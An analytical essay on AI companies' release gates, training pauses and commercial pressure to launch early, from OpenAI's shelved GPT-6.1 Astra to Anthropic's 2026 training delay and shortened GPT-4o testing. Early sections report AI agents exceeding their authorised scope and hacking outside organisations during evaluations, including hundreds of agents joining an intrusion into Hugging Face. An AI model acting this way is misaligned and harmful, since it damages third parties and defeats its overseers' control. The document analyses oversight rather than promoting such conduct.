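OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which dates the decision to 28 September 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An email assistant with this fault might summarise a user's mail as asked and then answer some of it without being told to.

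The restrictions OpenAI used for Astra would have helped much less here. Vetting keeps out people who want to misuse a model, but GPT-6.1 Astra would still sometimes have exceeded an honest user's instructions. OpenAI could have removed the tools that let the model act, but much of such a model's value comes from its ability to do long tasks by itself. KTVU reports that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

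The thezvi post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* grants that the major laboratories test their models before release but doubts that the results affect release decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that they sometimes do. OpenAI had planned to release the model but cancelled the launch after its researchers objected on the basis of test results. This is still one decision at one company, and outsiders would need the failure rate and the threshold to judge how far short the model fell. A company might call off a launch because of a serious fault, or because a small fault had become embarrassing after a summer of incidents, and outsiders could hardly tell which.

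### When the harm comes before the launch

No release gate could have stopped the most serious of those incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and one of the models that played a key role had not been released. Fortune reports that OpenAI has never publicly named this model and has since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was also involved. OpenAI only learned of the attack about a week later.

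A gate at public launch is enough only if a model can't do much harm before the public has it. This is roughly true of a program that only answers questions, but false of agents that can run code and may find a way onto the internet. Testing these agents can cause the harm the test is meant to measure. The email assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. If testers attack it while it is connected to the company's real mail server, a successful attack sends a real file to a real address weeks before the board meets.

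Other developers had similar failures during tests in 2026. KTVU lists three:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Meta's Muse hacked another company after a mistake in the settings of a test gave it internet access.
- Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

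These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because companies find the incidents by searching their own records and may miss some. But four large developers made broadly the same mistake, which suggests that their evaluations had weaker controls than their products.

The Hugging Face incident is also better documented than any of the held launches. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Most of the other cases have no injured party whose records can be compared with the developer's account.

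### OpenAI's pause in August

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put what amounts to a gate in front of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the incident and the early results on Astra as the two reasons. The company also acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

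For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In its research clusters, according to Help Net Security, it also stopped running frontier models on any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It later restored a narrower and safer way to run code, then assessed jobs one by one before letting them resume. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer products continued during the pause, as did some smaller training runs and evaluations.

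OpenAI delayed the largest planned run for longer. It first used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards, then restarted the large run on 28 August. Even then, it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. This is staged release applied to training, and it has the usual weakness that a larger run may produce behaviour the smaller ones didn't.

When it restarted work, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as people intend) into the secured environments. This was sensible, because a pause is supposed to give safety researchers more time, and they lose that time if their work stops too. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed on hold until engineers had upgraded the systems they ran on.

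The pause was expensive, but no one outside the company knows the total cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost", and reports experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes the research lost to the pause. Some of the expense came from doing the work late. If a company sets its isolation requirements before it builds a research cluster, it doesn't have to stop the cluster later and move its jobs elsewhere.

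### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic described holds at several different points in a model's life in one announcement, and some news reports ran them together. Its source is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposes legislation. The essay covers three decisions to hold something back and one new waiting rule:

| What Anthropic held back | Reason given | Length |
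|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
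| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | To slow the process by which AI improves AI | 14 days |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Misuse classifiers are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause and the internal limit, but opens by applying the six-week delay to a model's public release. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to release, but the article is about training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to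 put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* both distinguish the training delay from the release pause.

The difference matters because the six-week delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so it took nothing away from customers. Rojas (2026) confirmed on 3 December, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that the current Claude models remained available. Anthropic had also kept launching products that autumn. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei says the separate pause on general release pushed back "some model launches", but without the models' names, it is hard to tell what customers would otherwise have received, or when.

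#### Holding back a model before it exists

Stopping before pretraining makes most sense as protection against theft. A model's weights exist from the first day of training, and a thief who copies them later gets the whole product without the company's filters or monitoring. The company therefore needs a secure place to keep them before training starts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. Anthropic is also improving its training data and, before adopting new training methods, checks whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

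Dozens of technical employees had already moved from model-building teams to safety and security work, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These moves are better evidence of a real delay than a new date, because the people who would have done the training are doing other work. Amodei also says that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since one flaw that gives access to the model weights matters more than thousands of minor ones.

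Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic itself will judge whether that progress is satisfactory. A written criterion, such as a team of skilled testers trying for a month and failing to reach the model's weights, would leave less room for argument.

In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would erase nearly half that lead. It is still much shorter than the four months he says the company held back Mythos.

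#### Limits on use inside the company

Anthropic's limit on internal use makes sense because a model can do harm before its release. An employee's AI agent may have access to the company's code and passwords, and perhaps to the systems that train the next model. In some ways this is more access than any customer would give it, so an internal gate needs its own criteria. The email assistant's first users are often the company's staff, and the takeover file is in their document store, so a "staff only" trial could expose what the threat model was written to protect.

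OpenAI now requires a safety review before its models are used internally, and it changes the safeguards at each stage. It starts with containment during research, moves to alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and then to protection against misuse at scale.

When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before letting researchers use it for one internal purpose, improving the abilities of later models. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

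A two-week wait would slow development only slightly. A developer that finished four such models a year would go without the newest one's help for 56 days, and its researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would add up to 240 to 360 days, or most of the year. Two weeks may be more useful for testing than for slowing development, if the tests are ready to run when training ends and a bad result can extend the wait.

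The exemption is also hard to police. Suppose a researcher uses the new model to build a better tool for finding errors in training data. The tool could make the next model both safer and more capable, and the company decides which purpose counts. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes that decision itself, and that the essay commits no one to check the 14 days or publish a log of jobs that used the new model.

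#### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training or will see it begin. But the post also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed some work.

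The prospectus also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it in his essay. This fits his claim that no incident forced Anthropic to act, but doesn't prove it, since a company could have a private reason for a delay in October just as it could in November.

Outsiders working inside the company could check more. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access". According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI actually gives evaluators the full access this phrase implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches reports that in METR's first published review of Anthropic, on the speed of the company's progress, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

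An evaluator needs to see much less secret material to check a delay than to check a model. The evaluator could compare the dated training plan and the conditions for starting with the record of when the computers began work, then publish only whether they matched. For the 14-day rule, a log of which jobs used the new model would be enough, provided the evaluator could also ask what the exempt jobs were for.

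## Where the pressure to launch early comes from

A company that delays a launch to make its product safer starts losing sales immediately, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the owners of files the product would otherwise leak. Economists and security researchers described this mismatch long before companies sold AI assistants.

### Why markets reward shipping first

A software company can fix a bug before release, which takes time, or release the product and patch it later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this choice. Its main point is that a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, because copying it is almost free. If a patch for the email assistant costs $200,000, that is $200 each for 1,000 customers but only 20 cents each for a million. A carmaker, by contrast, has to pay a mechanic for every car it recalls. A software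 company therefore has more reason to release early and patch bugs later when its market is larger.

In the model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so not every company launches too soon. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but its customers get the product sooner and it spends more on patches. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a software monopolist releases a buggier product, and spends more on supporting it later, than a physical-goods monopolist with similar costs.

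This argument for early release is much weaker when a patch can't repair the damage. If the assistant sometimes crashes, users lose a few minutes each time until a patch arrives. If it sends the takeover file to a stranger, a patch can't get the file back. And if David C of the NCSC is right about prompt injection, developers can't write a patch that removes the flaw. Its makers could reasonably sell first and fix later with a fault in the calendar display, but not with one in the sending function.

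In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper he gave in December 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure systems at least as much on bad incentives as on bad technology. Many people date the economics of security to this paper, as he recalls in *Security Economics*. He pointed to three features of software markets: a product becomes more useful as more people use it, the first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap, and customers find it costly to switch. Together these tend to produce a few dominant companies, so arriving early is worth a great deal. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

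Buyers also struggle to reward the more careful company, because they can't judge how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed an example from the used-car market, with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will offer no more than the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, and soon only bad cars are left. If customers can't tell a secure email assistant from an insecure one, they won't pay extra for the secure one, and its makers can't recover the cost of a delay.

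Anderson's most direct evidence concerned who pays for a failure. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks spent less on security than the European banks but suffered much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the liability rule, but the lower US fraud is hard to explain by spending. In *The Threat*, Anderson described the general problem as one where Alice guards a system and Bob pays when it fails. In an interview for TechRadar's *Security and your mother's Linux box*, he said the car industry had needed two generations and litigation to fix the same problem.

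### A model of a race

Frontier developers may feel this pressure more strongly if they believe that whoever builds a very powerful AI first will gain an enormous advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what would happen if that belief were true.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than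 a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when these are equal:

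s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which everyone knows everyone's. Setting μ at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
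|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the danger in this table, but adding teams makes a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

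These percentages are not forecasts. They come from a model in which precautions always slow a team down, each team chooses its safety level once, and the first to finish takes the prize. In practice, an email assistant that launches second can still sell well. Even among frontier developers, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of the paid products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A developer has less to gain from cutting a test short if it expects to be overtaken within months anyway.

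The model is more useful for showing how teams that each choose sensibly can reach an outcome they would all like to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects or agreeing to move away from the equilibrium together. Anthropic seems to reason similarly. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company commits in its October 2026 prospectus to hosting embedded evaluators, but treats the rest of its plan to slow AI development as something the whole industry has to do. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its own training. A developer can evidently be somewhat cautious without an agreement, though the delay doesn't show how cautious.

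In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing information about a team's progress makes its rivals take more risks, which is a problem for anyone who wants more openness. One example of such information is METR's estimate, reported by the Associated Press, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But outsiders need such figures to check a promise to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Their model doesn't include an inspector who can catch a team skimping on safety, so it can't show whether openness would be worth the added risk.

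### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The assistant's makers can launch now or spend six more weeks on security. The delay would cost them $12 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. An incident would do $300 million of harm, of which the makers would bear $100 million in compensation, repairs and lost customers. The companies whose files leaked and other outsiders would bear the other $200 million.

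| Whose losses count | Expected loss if they launch now | Expected loss after the delay | Saving from the delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers' only | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Everyone's | $30 million | $12 million | $18 million | $12 million |

Delaying the launch would cost the makers $12 million and save them $6 million, so they launch, even if everyone in the company is careful and honest. The delay would save everyone, including the makers, a total of $18 million, which is $6 million more than it costs.

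The makers' choice depends on L, the part of the harm they would bear. The delay lowers the chance of an incident by six percentage points, so it saves them 0.06 × L on average. That exceeds the delay's $12 million cost once L exceeds $200 million, or two-thirds of the total harm. A court ruling or customer contract that moved enough of the loss onto the makers would change their decision, even if the product stayed the same. Insurance could reverse that effect by covering their loss, unless the insurer charged more for an early launch.

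The six-point reduction is the hardest number to estimate. Even if 3,000 hostile emails all fail, some doubt remains about how often attacks work, and the test doesn't measure how many attackers will try. Counting everyone's losses, the delay has to cut the chance of an incident by at least four points to be worth $12 million. A cut from 10% to 8% would save only $6 million.

The size of the harm is nearly as uncertain, because a few very large incidents may account for most of it. One leaked takeover plan could cost more than a hundred leaked price lists. The cost of delay is the easiest figure to produce, since the sales team knows which contracts depend on the launch date. Reviewers at the release gate therefore weigh a fairly exact cost against a guess about risk, and can easily give the exact number too much weight.

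### The case for launching early

The table leaves out the people who would have used the assistant during those six weeks. If 100,000 office workers would each have gained $10 a week from it, the delay costs them $6 million. With the makers' $12 million, the total cost is $18 million, which equals the benefit of the delay. At $20 a week, launching now would be better overall. A product that detects disease or blocks fraud could easily pass the break-even point.

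Some of the makers' $12 million may not be a loss to society, though. If $4 million of it is sales that go to a rival, the rival gets the money and customers still get an assistant. Whether those customers are better or worse off depends on how secure the rival's product is. Developers often justify launching first by arguing that a rival's product would be less secure. They can be right, but a company that makes this argument should have some evidence about the rival.

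Developers also learn things from an early release that they can't learn from testing. During limited internal use, OpenAI found failures in its long-horizon model that earlier evaluations had missed. This supports a staged release more than a launch to everyone, though some problems appear only at scale, including attacks by criminals who wouldn't target a product with only 200 users.

### From the boardroom to the test schedule

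The pressure may start inside a company with a reasonable request. Suppose the board of the company making the assistant sees that competitors have AI products and asks the chief executive for results this year. The chief executive gives the product director a target of one launch by the end of September, with a bonus for meeting it. The director's team draws up a 26-week plan: four weeks for design, fourteen for building, six for attack testing, and two for repairs and the final decision. In the tenth week, the marketing department announces the launch date at a conference.

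Building then takes eighteen weeks instead of fourteen. The design work is finished, customers already know the launch date, and testing is the only large block of time left, so the team cuts it from six weeks to two.

If testers can try 500 new hostile emails a week, they now have time for 1,000 instead of 3,000. If none succeed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3% rather than 0.1%. If the true rate were at that bound, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than 10%. The team also no longer has time to fix a serious flaw and test the repair with new emails. Because the builders finished late, the makers now need either a delay or an exception to their criterion of 3,000 emails.

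The bonus makes this worse because the director loses money by delaying. Suppose the director gets $40,000 for launching on time and nothing otherwise, and the delay would cut the chance of an incident by six percentage points, as in the worked example. The director would then gain financially from waiting only if an incident would cost them personally more than $40,000 ÷ 0.06, or about $667,000. Few employees stand to lose that much, and the director may have changed jobs before anyone discovers a leak.

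A delay does more harm once the launch date is public. Before the announcement, a four-week delay would lose the company four weeks of sales. Afterwards, it also means an apology, some questions from customers and perhaps a fall in confidence among investors. The company can avoid most of this by announcing the date only after the product passes its release gate, or by promising a quarter instead of a day. Either choice gives up some publicity and leaves sales staff with less to offer customers who are comparing the product with a rival.

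### What surveys show about pressure

The most direct figures on pressure come from a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers by TrendAI, a security vendor, which MSP Channel's *Assessing AI deployment risks and security challenges* summarises. In the survey, 67% reported feeling pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but went ahead because of competitive and internal demands. That is about 530 people if it means one in seven of all respondents, or about 350 if it means one in seven of those who felt pressure.

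TrendAI sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The summary doesn't give the survey's exact question or dates, and both could affect the answers. Someone could report pressure after a single impatient email from a sales manager. A respondent could also feel pressure and refuse, so the 67% figure doesn't measure how many companies approved an unsafe product. The "extreme" group is smaller but more informative, because those people say they proceeded.

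In the same survey, 57% said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, and about 38% of organisations had comprehensive AI policies. According to the summary, security teams often respond to decisions to deploy AI that others have already made. If this is common, some companies are consulting their reviewers too late rather than overruling them.

A survey by the consultancy Deloitte helps explain why security staff may hear about launches late. It covered 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and ran from 22 December 2025 to 23 February 2026. Only 11% identified legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives, and people plan their time around the colleagues they need to meet their targets. The survey didn't measure pressure to launch, however, and a leader can respect the lawyers without considering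 them critical to a target. Deloitte also sells advice on governing AI, so it too has something to gain from the finding.

Neither result shows how much of the pressure comes from boards. TrendAI's figure combines competitive and internal demands, and an internal demand could come from a director, the respondent's own manager or a colleague who wants a new tool. Deloitte's respondents were mostly technology executives. They can describe their own targets, but a board may have set those targets or merely accepted a plan the executives proposed. To find out who first proposed a launch date, a better survey would ask directors, the chief executive and the security chief of the same company. Until someone does that, the idea that the pressure starts with boards is a plausible guess.

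### What pushes directors the other way

Directors also have legal reasons to care about safety. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. This is called the Caremark duty, after a health-care company involved in a 1996 case in the state's Court of Chancery. Directors can breach it by failing to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or by knowingly ignoring the system's warnings.

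Shareholders rarely got far with such claims until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was mission critical for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

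An AI company's lawyers could tell its board that model security is just as critical to its business, and that the board therefore needs regular reports on it. But both cases concerned physical safety in regulated industries, and both decisions addressed only whether a claim could go forward. In 2022, by contrast, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, because poor oversight of cybersecurity didn't amount to bad faith.

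The oversight duty also has little effect on the release decision itself. A board may be in legal trouble if it never hears about the takeover file, but it has usually met its duty if it discusses the file honestly and launches anyway, because Delaware courts seldom second-guess an informed business decision. The duty is therefore a good reason to give directors the security team's report, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on it.

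Companies can also tie executives' pay to security. Microsoft did this in 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security culture. Brad Smith, the company's president, told a congressional committee that a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. This sends staff a clear signal, but the amount is small compared with the rest of an executive's pay. Suppose an executive holds $8 million in shares and can earn a $2 million bonus, half of it for individual performance. A third of that half is about $333,000. If an early launch raises the share price by 5%, the executive gains $400,000, which is more than the whole security payment they could lose.

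The effect of paying executives for security also depends on what the company measures. If it counts reported incidents, executives have a reason not to look for them. Paying for completed tests or for repairs made on time avoids that, though people can then finish many easy tests and leave the hard one. Deloitte found that many companies judge their security chiefs partly on how well they build security into AI projects and on the business value they enable by reducing risk. Those measures could encourage a security chief to join projects early, but they could also make the chief slower to object if colleagues come to see a blocked project as lost business value.

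### Anthropic's prospectus

These pressures combined at Anthropic when it went public on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81 billion, which the Associated Press calls the largest initial public offering on record. Beforehand, the company had to describe its risks to investors, including the risks of being slow.

Anthropic says new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), a Reuters article based on a draft of the filing, reports that the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. That share overstates the revenue a delay would lose, because many customers would have kept using an older model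 if the new one hadn't arrived. Some would have moved to a competitor, but the figure doesn't show how many.

Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also told investors its precautions might hold back its models while less careful rivals pull ahead. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee it will get them right. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus on the opposite danger, that models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulators stepping in and damage to the business.

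Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so a long list of dangers is weak evidence of how the company will behave. thezvi, who read Anthropic's IPO filing closely, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, is more troubled by what investors were being asked to fund, which he describes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* as a race towards more autonomous AI, run by a company that admits capability could outpace safety.

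Fixed costs may create more pressure to launch early than investors do. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. It must pay even if sales fall, and NDTV Profit notes that its revenue rises and falls with use. Some of that computing is still used during a delay, since existing models run on it and safety researchers need it. But a company with commitments this large has planned on steady growth, and each postponed model puts that plan at risk.

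However, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, according to thezvi. It can comfortably afford a six-week delay, and if it avoids longer ones, that is probably more from fear of losing ground to rivals than from lack of money.

### Whether shareholders can force a launch

Public shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic's release decisions. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but the founders can outvote all of them together. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and concludes that public shareholders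 will have no voice at all.

thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and doubts that it is really a safety body. If that reading is right, the protection against impatient shareholders depends mostly on the founders, whose wealth depends on the share price.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty gives directors legal protection if they choose a delay that costs money, but it doesn't require them to delay. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so someone whose file leaked could not. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that the company's status could lead some investors to discount the stock. However, investors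 who expect the company to put safety first may also be less disappointed when it does.

The share price can still influence the people who make release decisions. Staff who own shares can see every day how a decision has affected their savings, and a company that pays staff in shares has to offer more shares when the price is low. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that holders of up to 303 million shares would be free to sell from 15 December. If some of them work on a release decision that month, they have a personal interest in the release date.

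A company can face pressure to launch early without being publicly listed. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of Opus nearly two months before its listing, ten days after Amodei called for slower development. OpenAI is still private, and Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027 to list, but it faces the same rivals and also depends on investors. The fairest test of the effect of listing would compare how each company handles similar faults before and after it lists, but Anthropic hasn't been public long enough for that.

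### The rise in Anthropic's shares

The shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. Nolan reported a jump of roughly 7% when the market opened, and the Associated Press reported a rise of 15.9% by the close, to $106.45. Because several other things happened that day, this one-day rise is very poor evidence that investors reward caution or that the pressure to launch early is weaker than executives think.

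- MSCI added the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- Investors were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations.
- Technology shares in general rose. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that the Nasdaq index gained 1.45% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 7.4%.

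The stock was also swinging widely before the announcement. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from the same German site, gives an offer price of $83, a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $91.88 on the Friday before the essay. The shares had already risen 24% from their low before the delay was announced. To isolate the effect of one announcement, analysts usually use months of prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then look for an unusually large movement. Anthropic had only six trading days of prices, too few for that estimate.

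Some of the news was already public. In September, Amodei had called for slower development, and according to Tech Trenches, the October prospectus mentioned a pretraining delay. The essay added the January date and Amodei's proposals for legislation, which could have moved the price by themselves.

The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the six-week training delay caused it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* puts the gain in the company's market value at about $190 billion, more than five times its revenue over the previous twelve months, and the delay could hardly be worth that much to shareholders. The rise does not show that the delay helped at all, since the other news could have outweighed a loss from it. The shares were down 2.6% the next morning before the US market opened, but that small fall is equally weak evidence that investors had changed their minds about safety.

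## How reviews give way under pressure

A company that is running late can shorten the tests, overrule the reviewer, skip the review once, call the launch an experiment, or rewrite the rule. These are all easier than abolishing the release gate, which late companies seldom do. Large AI companies have used all five methods. The cases below date from 2022 to 2025, except for the rule changes, and some of the companies have since changed their practices.

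Much of the evidence comes from staff who spoke to reporters, often anonymously. Staff who thought a launch went badly are more likely to speak to reporters than those who were content with it, so the companies' answers deserve the same attention as the complaints.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company's safety staff then ran their tests for catastrophic risks in one week. One of the paper's three anonymous sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, later reported that the testing took nine days.

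The tests decided whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models it scored as "medium" risk or below after adding protections. GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to apply that rule.

A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders in April that if any of the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

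The fallback was a good idea because it let the testers fail the new version without cancelling the launch. But it could help only if the problem surfaced within the week and somebody had time to act on it. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

Outside testing continued after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 external red teamers who worked from early March to late June. The later testing may have concerned some audio and video features that OpenAI had held back for more safety work, so it doesn't prove that the company launched with essential tests unfinished. Outsiders couldn't check the results of the week of tests for most of the summer, because OpenAI didn't publish its risk scores until 8 August, about twelve weeks after launch.

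A member of the testing team recalled that the staff concluded, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners and promised to allow more time in future.

Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test OpenAI's newest models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares this with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The two periods are probably not directly comparable, since OpenAI also spent those six months training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. But Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person who knew the GPT-4 work, who said testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testing for a week would have missed those capabilities.

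OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does speed up existing tests, because a program can run thousands of them overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for, and the dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been of this kind.

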